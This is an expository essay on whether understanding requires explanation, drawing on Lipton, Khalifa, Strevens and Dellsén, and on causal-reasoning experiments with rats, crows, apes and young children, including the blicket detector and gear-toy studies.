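In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa examines each of Lipton's cases. He mostly accepts that the people in them understand something, but argues that in each case there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give them all the understanding they already have and more. He therefore treats explanation as the ideal by which we should measure other kinds of understanding, even when we have to do without it.

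Lipton's example for causes is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from the earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop, drift backwards against the stars for several weeks, and then carry on. If you turn the handle of an orrery and watch, you can see that this happens when the earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars. Lipton thinks someone could come to understand the backward motion this way and still be unable to convey what she had learned except by showing you the orrery. He says something similar about a scientist who has become expert at using a complicated machine. These people know about causes, but according to Lipton their understanding is tacit, and they have no explanation because an explanation has to be explicit.

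Strevens denies this. He thinks a person can grasp a proposition without being able to express it, so the woman with the orrery has an explanation but is the wrong person to communicate it.

Khalifa imagines Dan, who can start and stop an oscillator by flipping a switch but may have no words for either. Emily can do the same, and she can also say in English that flipping the switch causes the object to oscillate. If having an explanation takes words, then Emily has something Dan lacks, which Khalifa calls semantic knowledge. She knows that a certain English sentence describes this causal fact. If it doesn't take words, then Dan already has an explanation, so he isn't an example of understanding without one. To support the second possibility, Khalifa adds Fred, who is mute and explains the oscillator in sign language. If Dan flips the switch a few times to show a visitor how the oscillator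 works, it is hard to say why Fred's gestures amount to an explanation and Dan's don't.

The second possibility is much more plausible. Emily's additional knowledge is about English. If that improved her understanding of the oscillator, learning to say the sentence in Portuguese would improve it further. In the terms Greco used for maps and cities, she knows more about a vehicle but no more about the object. Khalifa rightly points out that students are often unconvincing when they complain that their essays don't reflect the depth of their understanding. But their teacher has to judge from the evidence she has, which may be only the essay.

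We can deal with Lipton's example of unification in much the same way. He takes it from Thomas Kuhn, who thought scientists learn to recognise and solve problems largely from model solutions. For instance, a student who has learned to solve problems about pendulums might see that a marble rolling back and forth in a bowl is the same sort of problem, without being able to say what the two have in common. Lipton holds that an analogy has unified the two problems for her, and that she has no explanation.

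Khalifa replies that unifying explanations apply one general pattern of reasoning to many cases. Bacteria, viruses and a patient's own immune cells all fit the pattern "an outside agent gets into the cell and disrupts it, so the cell stops working". If the student has tacitly picked up a pattern like this, she has a tacit explanation, and if she hasn't, someone who had would understand more. We could find out which by asking her what happens if we shorten the pendulum's string, and what the corresponding change to the bowl would be. She has the pattern if she sees that a more tightly curved bowl would also speed up the marble, but if she only has a feeling that the two problems are alike, she doesn't understand much.

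### The lucky punch and the falling stones

Lipton's other two benefits, knowledge of possibility and of necessity, pose a harder problem, because his examples would still be puzzling even if everyone in them were perfectly articulate.

To show that we can understand something by knowing what was possible, Lipton describes a boxing match between Able and Baker. Baker is a much better boxer but has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks him out with a lucky punch. Lipton thinks that someone who knows only about the fix has some understanding of why Able won, since she knows that he would have won anyway. She has no correct explanation, because the fix didn't cause his win. Strevens replies that she merely thinks she understands, since she has the wrong explanation. Khalifa says that she understands something, but that someone who also knew about the punch would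 understand more.

Able's victory didn't depend on the punch by itself or on the fix by itself. He would still have won in the tenth round if the punch had missed, and in the fifth if the fight had been honest (assuming that the punch really was luck). Baker would have won only if there had been neither a punch nor a fix.

Suppose one spectator knows about the fix but not the punch. She can tell us what would have happened if the punch had missed, but she wrongly thinks that Baker would have won an honest fight. A second spectator saw the punch but doesn't know about the fix. He is right about the honest fight, but wrongly thinks that Baker would have won if the punch had missed. Each gets one what-if question right and one wrong, but only the second knows what actually won the fight. If we think, as Strevens does, that he understands the result better, we are asking for knowledge of how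 it really came about as well as correct answers to what-if questions. That seems reasonable if the question is why Able won, but the first spectator can better explain why Able was bound to win.

The example of necessity is Galileo's argument that heavier things don't fall faster if air resistance is ignored. If they did, a heavy stone might fall at a speed of 8 and a light one at 4. If the two were tied together, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. It can't do both, so the speed of a fall can't depend on weight in this way.

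Lipton thinks that anyone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass. He doesn't count the argument as an explanation, because it shows only that the opposite assumption leads to a contradiction, without directly showing why the two are independent. Strevens notes that the scientific explanation ultimately comes from general relativity.

Strevens observes that Galileo's argument works only because we assume a bit of rope makes no difference to how things fall. If assumptions like that are part of the correct physical explanation, then anyone who finds the argument illuminating has implicitly grasped part of that explanation. If they aren't, she has only an impression of understanding, like the creationists. Khalifa says Galileo was ruling out a rival explanation, since Aristotle's followers thought mass explained how fast things fell. He calls this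 critical information. A person who knows the true explanation should also be able to rule out the false one, so she would understand more than Galileo did.

All of this may be correct, but neither reply settles whether someone who knows only Galileo's argument has learned anything about falling bodies. She surely has, because she can now correctly say that a cannonball wouldn't fall faster if it were twice as heavy. But the argument won't help her say how it would fall on the moon.

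### Skill with a theory

Henk de Regt thinks that scientific understanding takes both an explanation and some skill. On his account, which Dellsén quotes, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and comes from a theory that is intelligible to them. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, reports that "intelligible" here means that scientists can recognise characteristic consequences of the theory without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a collection of moving molecules can see, without using a formula, that heating it in a sealed can will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

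De Regt's skill looks much like Grimm's grasping, except that de Regt applies it to scientific theories. Strevens accepts that some understanding is active in this way, but thinks it is understanding of a theory, which he calls "understanding with". A historian of chemistry who can use phlogiston theory to produce all the explanations its supporters would have given understands the theory well. The supporters could do that too, but they didn't understand combustion. De Regt, writing with Dennis Dieks, also required anyone who understands a phenomenon to be able to construct its explanation from the theory. Strevens finds this far too demanding, because many of us understand the tides but could never have worked out the explanation from the physics of gravity. He would count the ability only as strong evidence of understanding.

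Kelp accuses both de Regt and the defenders of explanation of making understanding too intellectual. Someone who follows Galileo's argument has no theory of how mass and acceleration are related, only a constraint on any such theory. Kelp also denies that understanding requires any ability to manipulate one's representations. He imagines an omniscient but entirely passive being, which knows what follows from what but can't draw an inference or make a prediction. He thinks it would still understand everything there is to understand.

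He may be right about this being, but it can answer every what-if question only because it has every answer stored. The rest of us, like the forecaster, have to work out most of the answers.

### When there is nothing to explain

Lipton's article was about understanding why something is so. Dellsén agrees with his opponents that this kind of understanding requires an explanation. He therefore rejects Lipton's claim that Galileo's argument shows us *why* acceleration is independent of mass. But he thinks the argument does improve our objectual understanding of gravity, just as learning that the needle doesn't affect the weather improves our understanding of storms.

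He gives a second example of the same kind. The sun and the moon look almost exactly the same size from the earth. This is a coincidence, though generations of astronomers suspected a connection. The sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. This example is weaker than Galileo's because it contains an explanation. How wide a distant thing looks is roughly its width divided by its distance, so the two factors of 400 cancel and the sun and moon look the same size. Only the match between the two ratios is left unexplained.

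Dellsén also uses the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. In Ernest Rutherford's earlier model, electrons circled a nucleus, but the model didn't specify which orbits they could occupy. Bohr allowed them only certain fixed orbits, so an electron could gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts as it jumped from one orbit to another. This explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Dellsén points out that the model explains the light, which isn't part of the atom, and that Bohr assumed the fixed orbits without explaining them. Yet people say that Bohr improved our understanding of the atom. Someone who thinks understanding requires an explanation can easily reply that hydrogen atoms give off the light, and that if doing so at those wavelengths counts as a feature of the atom, Bohr did explain one of its features.

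In Dellsén's most persuasive cases, no explanation exists. Jonathan Kvanvig imagined a system in which an electron goes left or right with equal probability, and nothing determines which. If it goes left, nothing explains why it went left rather than right, but we can still understand the system. According to Dellsén, Khalifa replied that a factor can help explain the outcome if the probabilities would have been different without it.

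So Dellsén changes the example. The electron now goes through one of two chance processes, and each of them sends it left with the same probability, say one half. If we learn that it went through the first process, then

P(left | first process) = P(left) = 0.5.

Learning which process the electron went through doesn't change the probability that it would go left, so even by Khalifa's generous standard the information doesn't help explain why it did. But we understand what happened better than we did before.

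Dellsén thinks that physics may contain a real example. The fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, and no accepted theory explains its value. If nothing explains it, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague who was still looking for an explanation. We don't know whether the value has an explanation, but Dellsén's argument needs only the possibility that it has none. To rule that out, his opponents would have to defend their definition with the strong claim that everything must have an explanation.

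Strevens discusses a similar case and describes it very differently. General relativity may be fundamental, in which case no further law explains it. He says physicists understand how to use it to explain other things, but nobody understands why it is true, and perhaps nobody ever will. That sounds as if we would always have failed to understand something. On Dellsén's account, a physicist who discovered that the theory depends on nothing deeper would have no further dependence to find there, and the discovery would improve her model.

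### Is the map an explanation?

Much of this disagreement is about whether an unspoken mental model counts as an explanation. If it does, the woman with the orrery has an explanation of why Mars appears to go backwards, Dan has one of the oscillator, and the toddler may have a small one of why the toy fell. Lipton's tacit cases are then not counterexamples to Strevens, who never required people to state their explanations. If only an explicit account counts, Lipton is right about all three people, but neither side has learned anything new about what is going on in those three people's heads.

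One way to separate the model from the explanation is to say that the explanation comes first and we build the model from it. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, we come to understand a phenomenon scientifically by drawing inferences from the explanations we are given, and so developing mental models with the right causal and logical properties. This describes a student with a textbook well, but it doesn't fit the toddler or the woman with the orrery, because nobody gave either of them an explanation.

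It seems better to count the toddler's mental map as an explanation. An accurate map with an arrow from the stand to the toy is at least a minimal account of why the toy fell, even if the toddler never expresses it. On this view, anyone who understands why something happened has an explanation of it, although she may be unable to state it.

Two disagreements remain. One is about understanding a whole system. A person can learn that mass makes no difference to how things fall, or that nothing determines which way an electron goes, and be able to say so, yet still have no explanation of the fall or the electron's path. Strevens could say that she has only understood *that* these things are so, while Dellsén would say that she understands the system better. By Grimm's test for grasping, Dellsén is right, because the person will now correctly answer some what-if questions that she used to get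 wrong.

The other disagreement is about people like Dan. The discussion so far assumes that something in his head represents the switch as the cause of the oscillation. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, proposes that to understand why something is so, a person must possess a representation of a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. This requires more of Dan than a habit of flipping switches, though he doesn't have to speak. If somebody cuts the wire in front of him and he reaches for the switch as confidently as before, he probably never had such a representation, and so had nothing in his head that Strevens or anyone else could call an explanation.

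## Do animals grasp what depends on what?

If Dan keeps reaching for the switch after somebody has cut the wire, we learn something about his understanding that we couldn't learn by watching him start and stop the oscillator. Psychologists need similar tests to find out what an animal grasps, because they can't ask it. A dog that gets excited when its owner picks up the lead may have noticed only that the lead comes before the walk.

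Two kinds of behaviour would be better evidence that an animal grasps what depends on what. The animal might treat an event differently if it had caused the event itself, just as a good forecaster wouldn't predict the weather from a barometer needle she had moved. Or it might see one thing cause another and then invent its own way to get the same result, without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

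In both cases, the experimenters have to look at what the animal does before it has practiced. Animals learn a great deal by *association*, in which a link between two events gets stronger as they keep occurring together. With enough practice, an animal could learn one response to seeing an event and another to producing it, without working out either from the other.

### Rats with a lever

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) gave rats a setup similar to a barometer. A flashing light stood in for the air pressure, a tone for the needle, and sugar water for the storm.

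*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes how 32 hungry rats were trained. On the first day, they learned to drink sugar water from a niche in the wall. On each of the next six days, every rat had four trials of each of three kinds. In the first kind, a light flashed for ten seconds and then a tone sounded for ten seconds. In the second, the light flashed and then the sugar water arrived. In the third, a noise sounded while the sugar water was there. (For some rats, clicks replaced the light, and the tone and the noise swapped roles.) A rat could therefore learn that the light led to both the tone and the sugar water, and that the noise went directly with the sugar water. There was no lever in the box during this training.

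On the eighth day, the experimenters added a lever to each box. For some rats, every press set off the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next box that heard the tone at the same moments, but whose own lever did nothing. Other pairs did the same with the noise, and the next day the rats switched both roles and sounds. No food came on either day. To measure how strongly each rat expected food, the experimenters counted how often it poked its nose into the food niche while the sound was on.

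A rat with the right map should expect food when it hears a tone it didn't make, because the light probably came on and caused the tone. If the rat made the tone itself, the tone is no evidence that the light came on, so it's no reason to expect food. But the noise was linked directly to food, so the rat should expect food after the noise whether or not it made the noise itself.

As the map predicts, rats that made the tone poked less than those that only heard it, while the two groups did not reliably differ when the sound was the noise. The noise result also rules out a simple alternative, that the rats poked less because they had never learned to connect the lever with food. In that case, they should have poked less after making the noise too.

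The experiment was small, though, with results from only 23 rats. The team left out five others that hadn't learned to poke during the light and lost the data from four more when equipment failed. The argument depends on the lever having changed the rats' response to the tone more than their response to the noise, and that comparison gave *p* = 0.05, right at the usual cut-off. If the lever really made the same difference to both, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

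In a second experiment, with 40 rats, half again learned that the light came before the tone, while the other half learned that the tone came before the light. All of them then learned that food followed the light. If the tone leads to the light and the light leads to food, a rat that makes the tone should expect food just as much as one that hears it. Consistent with this, making the tone reduced poking only in the rats that had learned that the light came first.

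But the rats that had learned the chain from tone to light to food didn't poke much in either case, so a drop would have been harder to detect. In a further experiment, rats trained on the chain poked more than rats that had encountered the tone and the light separately, so they had evidently learned something about the chain. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats can reason with causal models, and that no associative theory of the time could explain this.

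### What else the rats might have been doing

In 2009, Dwyer, Starns and Honey repeated the experiment and recorded the rats' use of the lever as well as their nose poking. Bowers and Timberlake report in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (2018) that the rats kept working the lever during the tone they had set off. They may have poked less simply because they were busy with the lever. Dwyer and his colleagues also found that with the noise and the chain, the two cases where Blaisdell's rats had shown no difference, rats poked less when they made the sound themselves.

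Blaisdell's team address this in their supplementary material. They point out that the rats that made the tone pressed the lever about as often as their partners did (21 times on average, against 19), and that rats could press for the noise and still poke a lot. But similar totals don't settle the question, because only the rats that made the tone were sure to be at the lever when the tone started. We can't compare even the totals for the second experiment, because a programming error lost the lever data. The argument therefore depends heavily on the noise and the chain, where one laboratory found no difference and another found one. Bowers and Timberlake are right to give more weight to the difference Dwyer found, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

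Kutlu and Schmajuk (2012), in *Classical conditioning mechanisms can differentiate between seeing and doing in rats*, explain the rats' behavior without a causal map. In their account, a lever press can become a signal that no food will come, because none ever comes during the test. Rats give the tone little attention, so the lever strongly affects how much they poke. They give much more attention to a noise that used to come with food. That noise then becomes a signal for no food itself, so the lever has less effect.

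Their model also predicted that in the first few trials of the test, the lever would reduce poking just as much for the noise and the chain as for the original tone, which is what Dwyer had found. Kutlu and Schmajuk obtained the data from Blaisdell's second experiment and from a follow-up by the same group, *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* by Leising, Wong and colleagues, and the early trials matched the prediction. This is better evidence for the model than a fit to already known results.

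Sawa, one of the original team, later tried to meet the objection that the rats were busy by comparing two groups that both used the lever. Sawa and Kurihara (2014), in *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, trained 12 rats with one event always coming before the others, as a cause should, and another 12 with the paired events happening at the same time. In the test, the rats trained with events in order poked less. The order made no difference for further rats that had the same training but no control over the sound or light in the test. These results seem to support the causal explanation, but the rats trained with events in order may also have been busier, since they pressed the lever about twice as often (14 times on average, against 7). Within each group, the rats that pressed more didn't reliably poke less, but with so few rats this is only weak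 evidence against the objection.

Bowers and Timberlake tracked rats more closely than anybody else had, recording where each of 20 rats was every tenth of a second, including before the tone. During the ten-second tone, rats that had set it off spent about 1.3 seconds less with their noses in the food trough than their partners did, which confirms the original finding. But in the ten seconds before the tone, they had spent about 1.2 seconds more there than their partners.

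Bowers and Timberlake explain this by how rats feed. A hungry rat noses around where it has found food, then grabs and bites anything about the size of prey, which in these boxes means the lever. So when a rat's press made the tone, the rat had just moved from nosing to grabbing. The partners, whose levers did nothing, went through the same stages when they pressed. They nosed the trough more than usual before a press, less than usual around it, and more again afterwards. Their presses made no tone, so the drop can't have come from discounting one. Pressing doesn't seem to have kept the rats at the lever either, since those that made the tone spent at least as much of its duration at the far end of the box as their partners did.

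This experiment tested only the original tone, so it can't show whether the noise and the chain really differ. It does show that rats can poke less after a press without reasoning about what the press caused.

It is also unclear what a perfectly rational rat would have done. The tone is useful evidence about the light only if the rat doesn't know whether the light came on, and in the first experiment the rat could have seen that it hadn't. Blaisdell and colleagues suppose that the rat thinks it missed the flash. Bowers and Timberlake reply that a rat that knew the light was off should ignore the tone whoever made it, so both groups should have poked equally. For the second experiment, the team took the bulb out of the box, because in a pilot study with the bulb in place, rats trained on the chain hadn't responded reliably to the tone. That suggests that rats notice an unlit bulb.

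Rats behave differently when they cause a tone than when they just hear one, but nobody has shown that they do this by removing an arrow from a causal map. Bowers and Timberlake leave open the possibility that rats reason about causes even if our theories of how they do it fail, just as things would still fall if all our theories of gravity failed.

### Crows, apes and pieces of string

Blaisdell's rats only had to press a lever that somebody had put in front of them. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave a harder task to New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. The crows could observe that one event went with another, and then had to produce the same effect with a new action of their own. Two-year-old children could do this, but the crows couldn't. Taylor's team concluded that being able to make complicated tools isn't enough for a species to be able to invent an intervention.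 The next year, Ivo Jacobs and colleagues argued in a reply that corvids, the family that includes crows, rooks and ravens, can invent interventions.

An animal can fail a causal test for reasons other than a lack of causal understanding. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, mention clumsiness, boredom and distraction. They also describe great apes that had to choose between an intact object and a broken one to pull in food. The apes chose correctly without training when the objects were string or cloth, but did no better than chance in six trials with wooden canes. Researchers who tested them only with canes would have badly underestimated them.

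Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli worry more about how we interpret success. They think only humans reinterpret what they see in terms of things they can't see, such as weight and force. In their view, other animals learn which visible patterns go with which results, and evolution may have given them a tendency to notice the patterns that usually matter. An ape could therefore seem to understand how string works when it had only learned, or inherited, a habit of avoiding gaps in it.

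Some of the evidence for this comes from a test in which an animal has to use a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without pushing it into a trap in the middle. Only a minority of the capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees tested learned to do this, even after dozens of attempts. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the trap could no longer catch anything, the successful animals still avoided it. This is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems, because avoiding a harmless trap didn't stop them from getting the food. Povinelli's own test with a broken tool is stronger evidence. He showed chimpanzees that one of two tools was in separate pieces, then lined up the pieces so that no gap was visible, and the chimpanzees no longer avoided the broken tool.

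Seed and colleagues did the opposite, keeping a visible gap but removing its physical connection with the food. Six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between two strings, each with food tied to the far end. One string had a five-centimetre gap in the middle. In one version, the apes could see both strings. In the other, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the experimenters stuck one broken and one unbroken piece of string on top of it, each directly above the matching real string. The apes could still get the food every time by avoiding the side with the gap.

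Five chimpanzees and three bonobos solved the task when they could see the real strings, some of them on the first or second day. None solved it with the lid on, even in 100 trials. (Most of the young children who started with the lid on also failed that version.) Seed and colleagues conclude that the apes weren't just learning quickly that a gap meant no food, since that rule would have worked equally well in both versions.

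This is a good argument against the view that apes will learn any visual cue that goes with food, but Penn and Povinelli never held that all cues were equal. An ape born with a tendency to pull things that visibly run all the way to the food would solve the task without the lid and fail it with the lid. Povinelli's lined-up pieces would fool it too. Researchers could learn more by letting an ape watch somebody knot the broken string together under the lid and seeing whether the ape changed its choice.

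Seed and colleagues put apes between the two extremes, which seems reasonable. In their view, apes know about the structure of physical things, such as whether they are connected, which is more than knowing how they look but doesn't require symbols. Penn and Povinelli's demand for a concept of unseen forces is also much like Salmon's demand for mechanisms, and by Salmon's standard Grimm wouldn't understand why an onion makes him cry. An ape doesn't need a concept of tension to grasp that pulling an intact string will move the food and pulling a broken one won't. To credit it with that grasp, we only need to know that its expectation depends on the connection and would change if the connection did.

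### More than one ability

James Woodward argues that causal thinking in adult humans is a bundle of abilities, and that other creatures may have some of them without the rest. A person can learn what follows from her own actions, from other people's actions, or from events that nobody produced. Someone who sees the wind shake apples from a tree, and then shakes the tree herself, has learned in the third way. This seems to be the hardest of the three, and the barometer experiment was exciting partly because it suggested that rats could learn this way.

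Woodward also separates knowing that one thing makes a difference to another from knowing how the two are physically connected. For example, chimpanzees choosing a tool to rake in food seemed to know that the tool had to touch the food, but not that it also had to be stiff enough, or have the right kind of end, to drag the food towards them.

A three-dimensional model of causal understanding builds on these ideas to compare species. Its dimensions are how many of Woodward's sources an animal can learn from, how well it can combine what it learns, and how flexibly it can use the result. An animal can be good at one of these and bad at another. The piping plover, a shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing to draw predators away from its nest, combines a lot of information to decide whether something is a predator. But once it has decided, it always responds in the same way.

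On this model, we can most safely say that rats learn what follows from their own actions. If Blaisdell is right, they can also learn from events they merely watch and apply this to an action they have never tried, which would move them a long way along all three dimensions. New Caledonian crows solve a wide range of tool problems and can tell how heavy something is by watching it move in a breeze, but, oddly, they are poor at copying other crows. Chimpanzees do learn from watching each other, and they can use a string's connection to food, at least while they can see the connection.

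These comparisons would be hard to make precise because there is no agreed way to turn the results of a string test or a lever test into a position on a scale. Averaging the abilities that make up each dimension, the model's proposed solution to a related problem, would also hide much of what is interesting. A bird that could learn from the wind but not from other birds might get the same score as a bird with the opposite abilities. It is more useful here to take one dependency at a time and ask whether the animal gets it right when something changes.

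### Wanting to know why

Animals might also have questions of their own, beyond those experimenters set. The philosopher Kristin Andrews describes seeking an explanation as a way to relieve a tension, such as the curiosity we feel when something doesn't fit. *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* (Völter, Lambert and Huber, 2020) points out that an animal could feel this tension without having words for it.

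Andrews also thinks such a search could be better evidence than a correct prediction. Her argument was about whether chimpanzees understand other minds, but Völter and colleagues extend it to causes. An animal may predict correctly because it has seen the same thing many times, but that doesn't explain as well why it investigates something that has just gone wrong. They suggest looking for information-seeking that starts when something contradicts what the animal knows, brings no direct reward, and includes actions that could reveal what happened. Human infants do this before they can talk. After seeing a toy car apparently roll off an edge without falling, they tend to drop it.

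Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii looked for something similar in chimpanzees. Over six months, they trained the chimpanzees to stand a block upright on a platform. Then they secretly swapped it for an identical-looking block that wouldn't stand. None of the chimpanzees examined it. Of 18 five-year-olds given the same task, 61% inspected the bottom of the block at least once, and two asked "Why?"

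Völter and colleagues think this comparison was unfair. The children had heard instructions and knew the aim was to make the block stand. The chimpanzees may only have learned a series of movements that led to food. If so, they would naturally blame their own movements when the food didn't come. They had also handled other blocks earlier that wouldn't stand, and may have got used to them. Those blocks had slightly bevelled ends, and the chimpanzees explored them about as much as the children did. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii attribute this to the unfamiliar shape, but the chimpanzees may have been curious about why the blocks fell until the novelty wore off.

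Results with birds are also mixed. In one study, kea (New Zealand parrots) and New Caledonian crows could pick the object that would work as a tool only if they had first had a chance to handle the objects. They learned something useful by exploring, but after finding out that weight mattered, for example, they didn't start lifting things more often to check. In another study, kakarikis (small parrots) got to know a red ball. An experimenter then replaced it with a ball of another colour, an object of another shape, or a ball that looked the same but rolled differently because of a metal bearing inside. Their exploration increased most when the object moved differently. They may have wanted to know why, or they may just have liked the way it moved.

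Having an explanation is easier than looking for one. If an accurate map of what depends on what counts as an explanation, an ape that avoids a broken string because it isn't connected to the food has a small explanation of why pulling it would fail. Blaisdell's rats would be an even better example if his account of them were right. On that account, a rat that made the tone by pressing a lever would take its press, not the light, to be the cause, and so would conclude that food was no more likely than usual. But if the rat had merely reached the stage of feeding at which rats bite levers, it needn't have had any explanation of the tone.

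Völter and colleagues suggest a test for seeking explanations that avoids some of the problems with the blocks. An animal would learn to get food from a dispenser by putting an object into it. One day, the food would come out in a different way, although the animal had done what it always did. It would already have the food and no immediate need to go back and examine the machine. If it went back anyway, we would still have to check that it wasn't just attracted by something new, as the kakarikis may have been.

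## Can children and adults grasp how a system works before they can say how?

Unlike apes, children can tell experimenters what they think, but a three-year-old's explanations are usually short and often wrong. Someone who relied on them might conclude that three-year-olds understand very little, so psychologists also give children simple machines and watch what they do.

The best known of these machines is the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when somebody puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter calls these blocks "blickets". Alison Gopnik and David Sobel used it with children aged two to four in *Detecting blickets* (2000). You can't tell a blicket by looking at it, and a hidden assistant controls the box, so the experimenters can show a child any pattern of results.

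In 2001, Gopnik, Sobel and two colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two blocks, A and B. A set off the box by itself, and B did not. The experimenter then put both blocks on the box together twice, and it lit up both times, so it had lit up on two of B's three turns. The children said A was a blicket 96% of the time, but said the same of B only 41% of the time. With another pair, the box also lit up on two of B's three turns, but B was always alone on it. The children then called B a blicket 81.5% of the time, so they weren't just counting how often the box lit up with B on it. When two-and-a-half-year-olds had to choose one block from the first kind of pair, they chose A 78% of the time.

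A child could do this by ignoring the turns with two blocks and remembering only what each block did by itself. This is a simple but sensible way to find out what B does, and an adult would probably do the same.

The children might still have learned only to attach the word "blicket" to blocks that went with music, so in a further experiment the researchers asked them to act. They put B on the box, and nothing happened. They replaced it with A, and the music started. Then they put B back beside A while the music kept playing, and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the music by taking off a block, but 75% of the time they took off only A. When each block had worked by itself, the children most often took off both at once, which they did half the time.

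### Blocks that nobody has tried alone

Suppose A and B set off the box together, and the experimenter then tries A alone. If nothing happens, B must be a blicket, but if the music plays, B may or may not be one. In a later study by Sobel and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds always called B a blicket when A had failed alone, but only 31% of the time when A had worked.

In *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009) point out that this comparison can't show that A's success made the children doubt B. The children may just have had a good reason to pick B when A failed. We also need to know what children say about a pair when nobody has tried either block alone.

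If half of all blocks are blickets, there are four equally likely possibilities for blocks A and B: both are blickets, only A is, only B is, or neither is. When the pair sets off the box, we can rule out "neither". B is a blicket in two of the three remaining possibilities, so the probability that it is one is 2/3. If A then sets off the box alone, only "both" and "only A" remain, and the probability falls to 1/2. If A fails alone, it rises to 1. So a child who reasons perfectly should become only slightly more doubtful about B when A works. Even if A's success didn't change her mind about B, her judgments in the two cases would still differ, because A's failure raises the probability from 2/3 to 1.

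With the extra comparison, McCormack's team found that five- and six-year-olds used what they knew about one block to judge the other, but four-year-olds didn't. The team also asked whether the box would have gone off if one of the two blocks hadn't been there, and again only the older children gave the right pattern of answers. The children had never seen that case, so they couldn't answer from memory.

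Younger children may know more than their answers to such questions show. McCormack and colleagues describe an experiment by Beckers and colleagues with three-year-olds. The children didn't use A's failure when judging whether B was a blicket, but they showed some sign of using it when choosing a block to make the machine go. We would expect this difference if children can act on a dependency before they can talk about it. The evidence is weak, though, because small children tend to say yes to questions like "Is this a blicket?", and choosing between two blocks avoids that problem.

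### Which gear turns which?

Blocks either work or they don't. A toy with two gears can work in several ways, even when it looks the same from the outside. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, built one with a switch on the front. When both gears were in place and the switch was on, both turned at the same moment, so nobody could tell by watching whether one was driving the other. But you can find out by taking off one gear at a time and turning the switch on again:

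| How the toy works | Yellow gear alone | Green gear alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow turns green | Turns | Stays still |
| Green turns yellow | Stays still | Turns |
| The switch turns each separately | Turns | Turns |
| Neither turns without the other | Stays still | Stays still |

The experimenter did this in front of 54 children, mostly four-year-olds, and asked each child which of three pictures showed how the toy worked. Between 65% and 86% of the children chose correctly, depending on the pictures and the arrangement of the toy, compared with the third expected from guessing.

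Another 16 children saw the same gears turning or staying still, but the toy faced away from them, so they couldn't see the switch. A gear might then have been still only because the switch was off. The children's choices were no better than chance, and half of them chose "neither turns without the other" whichever arrangement they had seen. So the children who could see the switch were probably taking it into account, not just looking for the gear that moved.

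These children could also put the possible answers into words. The experimenter described each picture, for example "Yellow makes green go", and asked the child to describe it again. The children had several explanations before they saw any evidence, and only had to work out which was right.

In a second experiment, Schulz and colleagues reversed the task. They showed 16 children the correct picture, held each gear above its peg in turn, and asked whether it would spin by itself. For each of the four arrangements, seven or eight children were right about both gears, compared with the four expected from guessing. Only two children were right about all four arrangements, but that is still far more than expected from guessing.

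The researchers also let children play with the toy. Half of those who played alone happened to try each gear on its own, as did 22 of the 28 who played in pairs. They didn't need to plan an experiment to do this. But trying both gears didn't always show them how the toy worked. Of the 18 children who had done so on a toy in which one gear drove the other, only seven chose the right picture. Ten thought that the switch turned each gear separately, perhaps because the two gears looked identical.

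### Toddlers and the spinning plane

Even babies can predict some events. *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024) describes an experiment in which an object falls towards a shelf hidden behind a screen. Four-month-olds look longer if the screen then lifts and the object is below the shelf, as if it had passed through. But two-year-olds who see an object fall towards the hidden shelf look for it under the shelf. Goddu and Gopnik argue that prediction alone doesn't show causal understanding.

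Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues, including Gopnik and James Woodward, tested whether toddlers would try to produce an event that they could predict (*Just do it?*, 2010). They showed children a block that slid along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. An orange wire connected the base to a toy plane, which lit up and spun when the block arrived. After four demonstrations, the block touched the base and the plane did nothing. Sixteen of the 18 toddlers, who were about two years old, and 16 of the 18 older children, who were about four, looked at the plane anyway, so both groups clearly expected it to spin.

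Then the experimenter gave the child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Ten of the 16 older children who had passed the looking test moved the block to the base within a minute, but none of the toddlers did. When the experimenter slid the block most of the way and invited the toddlers to finish, 14 pushed it against the base, but none of them looked to see whether the plane would spin. After moving the block themselves, 14 of the older children did look.

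The toddlers were right in one way, because a person behind the stage was moving the block and switching on the plane, so the block was really like the barometer needle. But the toddlers had no way of knowing this, and they could easily have found out by trying the block. They weren't bored by the plane, since they all started it again and again after the experimenters showed them that the block could start it.

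Toddlers did much better with a little help. When the experimenter's hand seemed to push the block during the demonstrations, 13 of 16 later looked at the plane after moving the block themselves. When the researchers removed the wire and fixed the plane directly to the base, 11 of 16 did. Saying "Look, the block can make it go!" before each demonstration also helped. Half the toddlers then looked, or 10 of 16 if the experimenter used different words when asking them to try. When she said "See the block? Here it goes!", only 1 of 16 looked. The researchers tested most of these groups in separate experiments, so small differences between them may not mean much, but the difference between 1 and 10 out of 16 is large.

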